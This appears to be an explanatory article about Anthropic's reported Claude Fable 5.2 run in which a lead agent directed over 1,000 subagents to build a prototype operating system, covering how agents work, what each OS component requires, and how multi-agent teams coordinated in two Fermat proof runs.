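# The operating system built from scratch by Claude Fable 5.2 agents

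## What did Anthropic announce, and what is a team of AI agents?

On 9 November 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, and showed a prototype operating system that the model had built. An operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Linux, is the software that starts a computer and runs every other program on it. An Anthropic engineer assigned the task, and Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 AI agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system starts on a laptop and includes its own kernel (the core that controls the processor, memory and devices), a windowed display and an installer. *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, an article from the Italian news site Punto Informatico, reported these details the next day.

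Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), presented two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a query, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the substitute is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

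Anthropic first released Fable and Mythos as a pair in June 2026, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reasoned that its findings about Mythos's alignment (how far the model avoids deception and other unwanted behaviour) would roughly hold for Fable too, because the two were the same model. Similarly, Mythos 5.2 could presumably build the software that Fable 5.2 built here, but Fable 5.2 can't do any work that its safeguards block.

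Anthropic presented the operating system in the launch post and in a video, "Claude Fable 5.2 builds an operating system from scratch". In the same post, it credits the new models with three working electronic devices, solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Punto Informatico, the operating system illustrated the model's strength in agentic programming, which is software work that a model does by itself over many steps. Anthropic doesn't mention the operating system on the product page, but it calls Fable 5.2 its "strongest lead agent" there and reports that in tests the model could run loosely defined engineering work for days.

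Other outlets reported the story on 10 November, mostly as plain fact. Rakt (2026), writing for the French site Journal du Geek, put the eight days in the headline, *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d’exploitation en 8 jours*. TechRadar, in the headline of *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, also reported that the model built an operating system from scratch. These articles do not confirm one another, because Anthropic is effectively their only source for the facts of the run. Punto Informatico lists Anthropic's post as its source, and the picture above Rakt's article is credited to Anthropic.

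### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text (and often images) and produces text. It can write a program but cannot run it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs this loop. It gives the model tools, typically a shell (which runs typed commands) and a file editor. It also passes messages in and out and limits what the agent may access.

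*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, a blog post about the earlier Claude Fable 5, gives a small example. The model had written a kernel compatible with that of Windows, and eleven of twelve tests passed in one run. The failure came from how the code handled the interrupt request level, a number that determines which interruptions a processor will accept at a given moment. On a real machine, each processor has its own. The model's code kept a single copy for everything, and because the tests ran at the same time, one test could change the number while another was relying on it. Fable 5 worked this out and gave each thread of the test program a separate copy, after which all twelve tests passed.

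The agent ran the tests, received the score of eleven out of twelve through the harness, and acted on that result by correcting the code. A chatbot that only provides code would have left the user to deal with the twelfth test.

A loop like this can do a lot of work from a short request. The software developer Simon Willison describes an example from June in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026). Willison noticed a stray scrollbar in a web application, gave Fable 5 a screenshot and one line asking it to look for the cause in the program's dependencies (the outside code it builds on), and left the computer for a few minutes. When Willison returned, the agent was opening browser windows and bringing up the faulty dialog, though it had not been told to use a browser. The harness had given the agent free access to Willison's own machine. For large teams, Anthropic has used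 sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can access.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. Fable 5's limit was 1 million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is enough for several novels, but an agent keeps filling it, since the window holds the task, every command, every file the agent opens and every page of test output.

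A separate run suggests how quickly a large job outgrows the context window. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents on an early version of the model produced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third of the roughly 6 billion output tokens that an earlier proof by Anthropic had taken, or about 2 million per agent on average, not counting what the agents read. If Fable 5.2's window is about the size of its predecessor's, a typical agent wrote more than its window could hold. Agents working at this scale therefore have to keep files and notes outside the model that they can return to.

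### Lead agents and subagents

One way around the limit is to give each part of a job to a different agent. A lead agent plans the work, divides it and assigns the parts to subagents. Each subagent works through its part in its own loop, with its own context window, and returns the result. Anthropic also calls subagents "helpers".

A lead agent can use a subagent much like any other tool. It sends a prompt and gets back an answer or a finished file, just as it sends a command to the shell and gets back the output. Anthropic's August 2026 research report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* found that agents cooperate efficiently when they use one another this way. They had trouble when they had to treat one another as long-lived peers, with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Having a lead direct subagents avoids that difficulty, at least where the job divides into clearly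 separate parts.

The agents in such a team can all use the same model and get their roles from their instructions. The Fermat run worked this way, with one lead and 999 helpers. Martin and colleagues told the lead to split the problem up and hand out the parts. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it when a task was unclear.

Anthropic said in August that agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (another word for the harness) and their underlying model. When all three are alike, agents tend to behave alike. In one of the company's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of changes to the code, with the same name. A thousand copies of one model therefore vary less than a thousand engineers with different training and habits, and much of the variety has to come from the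 different tasks that the lead assigns.

Teams of this kind existed before Fable 5.2. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026), a blog post from February, describes the same arrangement in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where users could turn it on in a settings file. A lead agent could assign research, debugging and building to several teammates at once. The operating system project used more than 1,000 agents and ran for eight days.

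### What is known about how the run was conducted

The only human involvement Anthropic has described is that an engineer set the task. Judging how much the model did alone would require the exact prompt, a record of any later interventions, the number of earlier failed attempts, and the number of agents working at any one time. None of these has been found. The Fermat run is the best available guide to what these details might be, but the two runs may have worked differently.

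The team started with an empty folder, so it had no code to build on, but the engineer's request could have been anything from one sentence to a long specification. No researcher steered the Fermat agents as they worked, but Martin and colleagues gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (smaller results) proved in the earlier project. Each sandbox also had the proof-checking language Lean and a large library of existing mathematics. The agents that built the operating system almost certainly had a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions. It is unknown whether they could also consult the internet or the source code of existing systems.

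Interventions are harder to determine, because a run can include automatic prompts as well as messages from a person. During the Fermat run, the harness automatically sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for customers, suggests that some such device is useful, since it has a section on cases where the model ends its turn before the work is done. It also has a section on steps that a person approves along the way. The statement that an engineer gave the task is equally compatible with a single message on the first day and with daily corrections, which would make the result a different kind of achievement.

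Anthropic's other large runs included failed attempts. Early attempts at the first Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Later, when the researchers ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine kept running out of memory, disk space or processor capacity. It would be surprising if an eight-day run with ten times as many agents had worked on the first try, but no count of earlier attempts has been published.

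The phrase "more than 1,000 agents" may also mean either the number working at any moment or the number that took part over the whole run, many of them only briefly. Punto Informatico reports that the agents worked without interruption for eight days, which favours the first reading, but a lead agent that started a new subagent for each small job would also soon pass 1,000. If 1,000 agents worked for the full eight days, or 192 hours, they put in 192,000 agent-hours, nearly seven times the total for the Fermat run. If each subagent lasted an hour, five or six at a time would have been enough, and the total would have been about 1,000 agent-hours.

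## What is in the operating system, and what did each part require?

According to Punto Informatico, the system has its own kernel, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer and built-in Claude features. A driver is the code an operating system uses to control one kind of device. WinFuture's *Fable 5.2 ist da, kann sogar ein vollwertiges Betriebssystem bauen* (2026), from the German technology press, gives a similar list, attributed to Anthropic, without the disk driver, login screen or Claude features. Neither article explains how the parts work. But laptop hardware determines much of what each part must do, so general knowledge of operating systems gives a fair idea of what the agents had to build.

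### Starting the laptop

When the laptop turns on, the processor first runs the firmware, software that the manufacturer put on a chip. The firmware prepares the memory and looks on the disk for a boot loader, a small program that copies the kernel into memory and starts it. Most current PCs follow the UEFI standard, which specifies the boot loader's location and format. The kernel also needs a map of the memory, because the firmware and some devices keep using parts of that memory.

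Mistakes at this stage are hard to diagnose because the kernel can't yet report them. If it writes over memory that the firmware still uses, the laptop may freeze with a black screen. Developers often have an early kernel send text through a serial port, a very simple connection that few laptops still have, but this doesn't help if the kernel stops before it can send anything. In *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part I*, Twinkle describes using v86, an existing emulator (a program that imitates a computer), to run the Windows-like kernel that Fable 5 began. v86 could not process a certain kind of error as a 64-bit processor would, and the kernel crashed before it had sent a single character.

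The project then wrote its own emulator, nanox, which puts the processor and memory in the state the kernel requires and jumps to the kernel's first instruction. Because nanox skips the firmware and the boot loader, a kernel that starts in it could still fail on a laptop. The Fable 5.2 system starts on a laptop, so it must have a boot loader that works with real firmware. The agents may have written it or used an existing one. *NexOS*, an operating system written in Rust and assembly language and not based on Linux, works with an existing boot loader called Limine.

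### The kernel

Once the kernel is running, it has to share out the memory, respond to devices, divide the processor's time and keep ordinary programs away from the hardware.

The kernel gives each program a page table, which maps the addresses the program uses to places in physical memory, usually in pages of 4,096 bytes. On a 64-bit PC processor with a four-level table, an address has 48 meaningful bits. The processor uses the first nine to pick one of 512 entries in the top table. That entry points to another table, where the next nine bits pick an entry, and so on for four levels. The last 12 bits pick one byte within the page. Such a table can cover 2^48 bytes, or about 280 trillion, but the kernel fills in only the parts it needs. Twinkle's emulated computer had 32,768 pages of memory, and 1,052 of them contained anything when the command prompt appeared.

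If a kernel releases a page that a program is still using and gives it to a second program, the two overwrite each other's data. The crash may come much later, in correct code. Each processor core also stores a few recent address translations, so when the kernel changes the map, it has to clear the outdated entries on every core. A kernel that doesn't do this may work well for hours before it fails.

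Devices signal the kernel through interrupts. An interrupt makes the processor pause its current work and run a part of the kernel called a handler. A key press, a finished disk read or a timer tick can cause one. The processor finds the right handler in a table that the kernel sets up as it starts. The processor also uses this table for errors, such as when a program tries to use memory it has no right to, and v86 could not carry out this step.

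Interrupts are difficult because of their timing. If one arrives while the kernel is halfway through adding an item to a list, and the handler reads that list, it will find the list in a broken state. Kernels prevent this by briefly blocking interrupts or by locking the list, but if the handler waits for a lock that the interrupted code holds, neither can continue and the machine freezes. The interrupt-level bug that Fable 5 corrected in its own kernel also came from shared data changing at the wrong moment.

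A timer interrupt also lets the kernel take the processor back from a program that would otherwise keep it. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that shares out processor time, then saves the program's registers (the processor's own small storage slots) and loads those of another. There is little to save, since the state of the processor and its devices in Twinkle's emulator came to only 624 bytes. Handling programs that are waiting is harder. A program that has requested data from the disk should sleep until the data arrives, but if the data arrives just before the program falls asleep, a badly written scheduler can leave it asleep forever. This fault might appear only once in a million switches.

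The kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode, where they can't operate devices or change the page tables. A program that needs a file makes a system call by putting its request in agreed registers and running a special instruction that switches the processor to the kernel. The kernel has to check everything in the request. For example, a malicious program might ask the kernel to read a file into an address inside the kernel's own memory. If the kernel copies the data there without checking the address, the program can take over the machine. A missing check like this doesn't affect ordinary use, so people may not notice it until someone attacks the system.

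It is unclear how much of this the Fable 5.2 kernel does. A system with files, windows and a network connection needs some way to manage memory and respond to devices, but it can work without the protective boundary, and a video of the new system would not show whether it has one. MS-DOS and the original Macintosh system let any program write anywhere in memory, and people used both for years.

A basic kernel probably took only a small part of the eight days. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes an earlier kernel of only about 5,100 lines. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche reports that the project then grew for another eight days, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, until it could load and run real Windows drivers and programs. If the work on the new system was divided similarly, most of it went into the parts around the kernel and making them work together.

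### Drivers for the disk, keyboard and network

Most current laptops store data on solid-state drives that use the NVMe standard. To read a file, the driver puts a command in a queue in memory and writes to a register on the drive to signal it. The drive copies the data straight into memory and raises an interrupt when it finishes. Page tables limit which memory programs can access, but they don't limit the drive, so if the driver supplies a wrong address, the drive can overwrite any part of memory, including the kernel. Some computers have a separate unit that limits where devices can write, but the kernel has to set that up too.

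The keyboard is easier. Many laptops still connect it through an interface from the 1980s, which sends the driver a number for each press and each release. Other models connect it through USB or another shared connection, which needs its own driver first. The numbers stand for key positions, not letters, so the system also needs a layout to turn them into characters. If the driver misses a key's release, the letter may repeat until the user presses another key.

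The difficulty of writing a network driver depends on the connection. An Ethernet driver mainly passes packets (small parcels of data) between memory and the network chip. A Wi-Fi driver usually has to load the manufacturer's software into the chip, find the available networks and join one with the right password and encryption. Many thin laptops have no Ethernet port. Wi-Fi support would be more impressive, but neither Punto Informatico nor WinFuture specifies which kind of connection the new system supports.

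An emulator can hide much of this work. Twinkle lists a serial port and a keyboard controller among the devices for nanox, but no disk or network card. The web page around the emulator supplies files directly. Real devices can be slow to respond, need pauses between commands or behave differently from their documentation.

### Permanent file storage

A disk gives the kernel only numbered blocks, which the file system organizes into named files and folders. *NexOS* includes the usual parts: a formatter to prepare an empty disk, a fixed-size record for each file, nested folders and a map of which blocks are in use. A short file's record can list its blocks directly. A long file's record points to another block that holds only block numbers. With 4,096-byte blocks and four-byte block numbers, one such block adds room for 1,024 more blocks, or 4 megabytes.

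The main difficulty is that saving a file changes several blocks, and the power can fail between changes. If the disk has stored the file's record but not the updated map, the map still shows the file's blocks as free, and the system will later write another file over them. A common precaution is to mark the disk as in use at startup and remove the mark at a normal shutdown. If the mark is still there at the next startup, the system runs a checker that looks for contradictions. *NexOS* has both a procedure for unclean shutdowns and a checker. Many mature file systems also keep a journal, a record of intended changes that lets them finish or undo interrupted work.

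In the two accounts of the Fable 5.2 system, "permanent" storage probably means only that files survive a restart. That requires a working disk driver and file system. It doesn't require either of these precautions, and a prototype without them could lose a user's files the first time the battery ran out.

### Windows, the login screen and the installer

The simplest way to show a picture is a framebuffer, an area of memory in which a few bytes set the colour of each pixel on the screen. UEFI firmware can provide one at startup, so a new system can draw windows without a driver for the graphics chip. Drawing this way is slow, because a 1920 by 1080 screen with four bytes per pixel needs about 8.3 megabytes per picture, or nearly 500 megabytes per second at 60 pictures per second. Simple window systems therefore redraw only what has changed. They also have to track which window is on top and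 send each key press to the right one.

*VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* reports that earlier models couldn't write "hello" to a framebuffer. With Opus 4.5 and later help from Google's Gemini, the developer got a system that runs the game DOOM, browses the web and starts on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer. Punto Informatico does not mention a driver for a graphics chip, a mouse or a touchpad in the Fable 5.2 system. The published list may well be incomplete, since a windowed system would be awkward to use without a pointer.

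A login screen depends on the layers below it for its security. A careful system stores a scrambled form of the password, scrambles what the user types in the same way and compares the two. This protects little unless the kernel boundary stops programs from writing to the kernel's memory and disk encryption stops a thief who removes the disk from reading it in another computer.

The installer copies the system onto the laptop's disk so that it can start without a USB stick. It reads the partition table, which lists the sections of the disk, then makes or chooses a partition for the new system, formats it, copies the files and registers the boot loader with the firmware. The installer needs a working disk driver, file system, display and keyboard. Formatting the wrong partition can erase everything the user had. *NexOS* has code that checks both common kinds of partition table.

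Installers also tend to carry over assumptions from the computer they were written on. PC Gamer reports that a YouTuber called tirimid tried Vib-OS, another system coded with Claude, in a virtual machine (a computer imitated within another), and the installer looked for a macOS-only utility. It is not known whether the Fable 5.2 installer works on any laptop other than the one in the demonstration.

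### Saving a sentence and opening it again

A simple test involves nearly all of these parts. Suppose that a user of the new system logs in, opens a text editor and types "Call Anna at noon." (Neither article mentions an editor, but a system with files and windows would probably have one.)

When the user presses C with the shift key, the keyboard raises interrupts, and the driver reads the numbers for the two keys. The layout turns them into a capital C. The window system passes the letter to the editor because the editor's window is active. The scheduler wakes the editor, which adds the letter to the text in its own pages of memory and draws it in the window. The window system then copies the changed part of the window to the framebuffer. These steps repeat for each of the other 17 characters, usually too quickly for the user to notice.

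The sentence is still only in memory. When the user saves it, the editor makes a system call, and the kernel checks the request. The file system finds a free block for the 18 bytes, marks it as used, makes a record for the file and adds the file's name to a folder. Saving even this short sentence can therefore change four places on the disk. The disk driver queues the writes, the drive carries them out, and an interrupt signals that they have finished.

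Restarting the laptop before reopening the file tests whether the sentence was saved to the disk. Without a restart, the sentence could appear even if nothing had reached the disk, because systems keep recently used files in memory, which is much faster. The kernel has to write all waiting data to the disk before the restart clears the memory. The firmware, the boot loader and the kernel then start as before, the file system has to recognise its own layout on the disk, and the user logs in again. When the user opens the file, the system finds its name in the folder, follows the record to the block and reads the 18 bytes into the editor's memory.

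If the sentence appears, the keyboard, the display, the file system, the disk driver and the boot process have all worked at least once. One success is weak evidence that the system can handle rare timing faults, power cuts or malicious programs.

### What the Claude features imply

Punto Informatico does not explain what the built-in Claude features do. If they send questions to a current Claude model, they need a network connection, because Anthropic runs these models in data centres and doesn't offer them for download. The rest of this account is inference from how internet services normally work.

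The laptop would first need an address on the local network, which it would usually request from the router. It would then use the name of Anthropic's server to look up the server's numerical address. To reach the server, it would need TCP, a set of rules for putting packets back in order and resending any that get lost. On top of TCP, it would need TLS, which encrypts the traffic and checks that the server is the right one. It could then send a question and display the reply.

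TLS is the most demanding of these. It requires cryptographic calculations, unpredictable random numbers, a list of trusted certificates and a clock that is roughly right. If the clock is badly wrong, a valid certificate looks expired and the connection fails. Poor random numbers are worse, because the connection appears to work but an eavesdropper may discover the keys. The agents could have written this code themselves, but most developers would use an existing, well-tested library.

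They could also have avoided the problem with a relay, a nearby computer that would take plain text from the laptop, make the encrypted connection to Anthropic and pass back the reply. The laptop would have needed only a simple link to that computer, perhaps without name lookup or encryption. The demonstration would have looked much the same to a viewer, but the operating system would have done much less.

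### What "from scratch" means

People usually say that an operating system is built from scratch when it doesn't use an existing kernel. A new desktop on top of Linux would not count. By this standard, the phrase in the title of Anthropic's video fits the reported facts, because the project started with an empty folder and ended with its own kernel.

An operating system built from scratch still relies on a lot of existing work. Its developers do not design the processor or write the firmware, and they follow published standards such as UEFI and NVMe because the devices would not work otherwise. They normally use an existing compiler. They can also borrow designs. The kernel that Fable 5 wrote is modeled on the structure of Windows, and any model's training data probably includes source code from existing systems.

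According to the two press accounts, the system has its own kernel and includes drivers, file storage and the other parts. Neither account specifies whether the boot loader, the fonts, the encryption code or parts of the drivers came from existing projects. An agent that starts in an empty folder can still download libraries. Doing so would be normal engineering, but it would mean that the agents wrote less of the system.

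Neither article gives the system's name, programming language, number of lines of code, processor type or laptop model, and neither mentions a licence or links to source code. By contrast, *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* (Tyson, 2026) lists three processor families for LiberNT, an AI-coded imitation of Windows, and reports that its developer released it under the GPL 3.0, a standard open-source licence. Outsiders could use the Fable 5.2 system's source code to look for borrowed parts and see whether the kernel checks its system calls. If they knew only the laptop model, they could at least work out which devices the drivers had to operate.

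### From a prototype to a system for daily use

The task was to build a prototype, Punto Informatico reports, and that word describes the result better than the headlines do. WinFuture's headline calls it "vollwertig" (full-fledged) and Punto Informatico's calls it complete, but a system can have one example of every important part and still be far from ready for everyday use.

Hardware is one reason. The accounts mention a laptop, but a system for general use has to work on thousands of models, with different Wi-Fi chips, touchpads, cameras and sound hardware. Drivers make up more than half of Linux's source code, after decades of work by many companies and volunteers. More agents could write more drivers, but they would need the devices, or very good imitations of them, to test them.

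People also need applications, and existing ones will not run on a new kernel unless it offers the system calls they expect. One solution is to imitate an established system closely. The kernel from the Fable 5 project can run some unmodified Microsoft programs that use only text, though Twinkle notes that it doesn't come close to matching Windows in features. Another solution is to adapt the source code of existing programs one by one. A modern web browser is among the hardest to adapt because it has many millions of lines of code and uses nearly everything an operating system provides.

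For as long as anyone used the system, someone would have to find security flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes in a way that attackers couldn't imitate. Punto Informatico recommends Mythos 5.2 for finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, because Fable 5.2's safeguards block most such requests. The model that built the system might therefore be unable to maintain it, at least in its public version.

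Finally, a laptop has to manage its power. Much of the information about the battery, fans and lid comes from small programs in the firmware, and on most PCs the kernel needs an interpreter to run them. Without one, the laptop may run hot, drain its battery in a couple of hours or fail to sleep when the user closes the lid. Sleep is especially difficult because many devices lose their settings when they lose power. When the laptop wakes, the drivers have to restore their devices in the right order, and a driver that works at every startup may still fail at this step.

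## How does one model direct a thousand others for days?

The parts of an operating system depend on one another in too many places for any agent to keep track of. The 1,000 Fermat agents wrote enough text to fill Fable 5's context window about 2,000 times.

The lead agent has the same limit, so it can't follow everything its subagents do. Suppose each of 999 subagents sends the lead a 200-token report every hour. The reports would total about 200,000 tokens an hour and fill a million-token window in five hours, even if the lead read no code. Over eight days, they would total about 38 million tokens.

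Agents that don't know the state of the project lose track of what others have decided, duplicate work or break each other's work. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani describes how a single agent loses important details as its conversation grows. He argues that adding agents makes matters worse if they can't share a task list or work out which tasks depend on others.

Anthropic's early attempts at the first Fermat proof failed this way. *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory whose software Anthropic then adopted, describes agents that lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Anthropic reported in September that the failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate (repetitive standard text).

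Anthropic has said little about how Fable 5.2 organised the operating system project, but the usual methods for large teams of agents are well documented, as are two large runs that produced proofs of Fermat's theorem.

### Dividing the work

A sensible first step for a lead agent is to define the interfaces, the agreed ways one part of a program uses another. A disk driver's interface might include a function that takes a block number and a memory address, copies the block to that address, and returns zero or an error number. The agent writing the file system needs to know only this interface, not the code that operates the drive, so it has more of its context window left for its own work.

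The interface has to be precise. Suppose one agent writes the driver to count in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and another writes a file system that calls it with positions in bytes. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, and the compiler may well accept both, because block numbers and byte positions are whole numbers. To read block 2, the file system passes 8,192, and the driver returns block 8,192, which is in a different part of the disk. If the file system is saving a file, it may overwrite another one.

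The lead then puts the tasks in order. According to Suiche, Fable 5 did this by itself for its Windows-like kernel, splitting it into seven tasks in order of dependency and working through them from top to bottom. A team can do better by working on several tasks at once when they are ready. To plan this, the lead needs a graph of which tasks must wait for which others. No task can wait for itself, even indirectly, so the graph has no loops and is called a directed acyclic graph.

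Building a small operating system might involve the ten tasks in this table. The tasks, their order and the hours are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic's project.

| Task | Waits for | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | nothing | 8 |
| Memory management | boot loader | 12 |
| Interrupts and timer | boot loader | 10 |
| Scheduler and system calls | memory management, interrupts | 16 |
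| Disk driver | memory management, interrupts | 12 |
| Keyboard driver | interrupts | 4 |
| File system | disk driver | 20 |
| Window system | scheduler, keyboard driver | 24 |
| Login screen | file system, window system | 6 |
| Installer | file system, window system | 12 |

One agent would need 124 hours for all of this. A team that followed the table strictly would need at least 72, however many agents it had, because five of the tasks have to be done in order. These are the boot loader, memory management, the scheduler, the window system and the installer, which take 72 hours in total.

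Fixed interfaces can shorten the wait. An agent can write the file system before the disk driver exists by using a stand-in, a few lines of code that follow the driver's interface but store the blocks in an ordinary file on the development machine. With stand-ins for everything, all ten tasks could start at once, and the longest would end after 24 hours. The team would then have to replace the stand-ins with the real parts and find the mismatches, which could easily take longer than writing the parts.

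Ten tasks are also far too few for 1,000 agents, so the lead has to split them further or let subagents do so. The file system task might be split into a formatter, a map of free blocks, nested folders and a checker, each with its own tests. Review and testing are easier to divide than writing because ten agents can look for faults in the same driver at once. The operating system agents did all three.

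### Sharing plans and claiming tasks

The lead keeps the interfaces, the plan and the reasons for its decisions in files, which it can reread when its context window fills up. A subagent reads only what concerns its task, ideally including the interfaces involved, the files it may change and the tests its code must pass.

A lead can assign every task itself, but if it had 999 subagents and each task took an hour, it would have to hand out a new one every 3.6 seconds. Alternatively, agents can take tasks from a shared list. *Claude Code Swarms* describes how Claude Code combines the two approaches. The lead creates and assigns tasks, the list makes each task available once the tasks it depends on are done, and an agent that has finished its task can claim another. Agents can also message each other directly through a mailbox.

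When agents claim tasks from the list, two of them may see the same free task at the same moment and both start on it. Copies of one model are especially likely to do this because they tend to make the same choices.

A database can prevent the clash with a transaction, a group of steps that it carries out completely or not at all, without interference from other requests. An agent might ask to claim task 214 only if it has no owner. If two agents send this request at the same time, the database completes one request and the other fails because the task now has an owner. The agent whose request failed picks a different task.

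The lead also has to revise the plan as results come in. For example, the agent working on the disk driver might discover that some drives limit how much data they accept in one command. The lead could then have the driver split large requests, which leaves the interface unchanged, or forbid callers from making them, which affects every agent whose code saves files. Changing the interface takes much more work after a few days than on the first morning.

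### Merging

If 1,000 agents edited the same files directly, one agent's half-finished change would nearly always be breaking the program for the others. Each agent therefore works on its own copy and makes its changes on a branch in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. When its tests pass, the agent asks to merge the branch into main, the version the whole team shares.

Git combines two sets of changes automatically if they affect different parts of the files. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and an agent or a person has to decide what the lines should be. But Git only compares text, so it would merge the disk driver that counts in blocks and the file system that counts in bytes without reporting a conflict. The team has to build and test the combined code to find such mistakes. An agent that has been working for hours should also bring the latest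 version of main into its own branch before it tests, since hundreds of merges may have happened since it started.

Merging can become the slowest part of the project. If changes enter main one at a time and each takes five minutes to build and test, a team can merge 12 an hour, or 2,304 in eight days, which is little more than two for each of 1,000 agents. A common remedy is to test a batch of changes together and separate them only if the batch fails. Another is to arrange the work so that most changes can't affect one another, as Anthropic did for its first Fermat proof.

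### The first Fermat proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. A version that a computer can check is much longer because it must include steps that mathematicians skip and results they take for granted. Anthropic's agents wrote their version in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows.

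After the failed attempts, the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, designed with collaborators at Columbia and elsewhere. The paper *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why having many agents fill the gaps in a shared set of files doesn't scale. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, even if only a proof changed. Agents that edit the same files also get in each other's way. Earlier projects handled this by sending all changes through a single merge queue, which became the bottleneck for large groups of agents.

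Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after it is published. To prove a theorem A, an agent can assume theorems B and C, even if they have no proofs yet. B and C then become separate tasks, and another agent can prove B without downloading or compiling A. Once both B and C have proofs, the platform counts A as proved. Agents can split B and C in the same way until the pieces are small enough to prove directly.

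The platform stores all of this as a directed acyclic graph, which agents can query for unproved statements that are ready to work on. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing result before trying to prove it. The person in charge of a project can set the main steps as milestones with one agreed wording, since several agents may otherwise formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways.

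The method can work even when some statements are wrong. In an earlier project on the platform, one agent built a proof on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing condition and published the corrected statement, which completed that part of the proof.

The Fermat run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and reached the final theorem on 17 August. Dozens of agents worked on it, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day and more than 10,000 on the sixth. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens to produce it.

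The timeline also shows the agents correcting the plan several times. On the fourth day, one agent checked another's estimate that a lemma would take days and found that its proof needed a theorem the project expected to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem of Barry Mazur. The agents shortened the estimate that afternoon and finished at about 9:40 that evening. Their estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high, so a schedule from the first day would have been of little use by the fifth.

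Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. They also followed progress through the platform, so they could learn that a result was available without having worked on its last step. Shortly after the platform marked Mazur's theorem as proved, three agents noted this within 25 seconds of one another.

People gave some of the direction, but accounts differ in how much they emphasize it. Martin and colleagues write that the run relied on direction from a researcher. Anthropic describes the mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions from Peng, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to the timeline, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. These descriptions can both be accurate, because Peng left the proofs to the agents but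 set some of the priorities, which is a large part of a lead's job.

### The second proof, by 1,000 agents

In what Martin and colleagues call a toy experiment, published on 9 November, an early version of Fable 5.2 had to reproduce the result without Prove2Me or a researcher steering. The lead and its 999 helpers had to prove 60 statements: the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description.

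Each agent had a shell and a file editor in a sandbox on its own lightweight virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. With separate machines, one agent's heavy computation no longer slowed the others, but the agents had no shared disk for exchanging files.

The researchers replaced it with a Git repository and a Postgres database, both outside the sandboxes. The repository held the Lean files and the plans, and each agent had its own branch. The database held instructions, tasks and notes. Agents used it to claim tasks, share what they had learned and record finished work. The agents had no internet access, and all traffic in or out of the sandboxes went through a single gateway, one of several safety measures.

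Postgres is an ordinary, widely used database, and agents work with it in SQL, a standard language for storing and finding data. Martin and colleagues chose it because it can organise almost any kind of information, its transactions can handle 1,000 agents writing at once, and Claude already knows SQL well. Unlike Prove2Me, it has no built-in way to represent theorems or dependencies. The researchers set the roles of lead and helper and let the agents organise the rest.

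For each of the 60 statements, the agents had to write a proof, build and check it with Lean's tools, and submit it to main, where a grader checked it again.

| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | comparable to Fable 5.1 | early Fable 5.2 |
| Starting point | one-line statement of the theorem, public Lean libraries | 60 statements, definitions, 47 proved lemmas, a short sketch, a public Lean library |
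| Direction by people | occasional messages about priorities | none during the run |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a Postgres database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length | 13 million lines | one-seventh as long |

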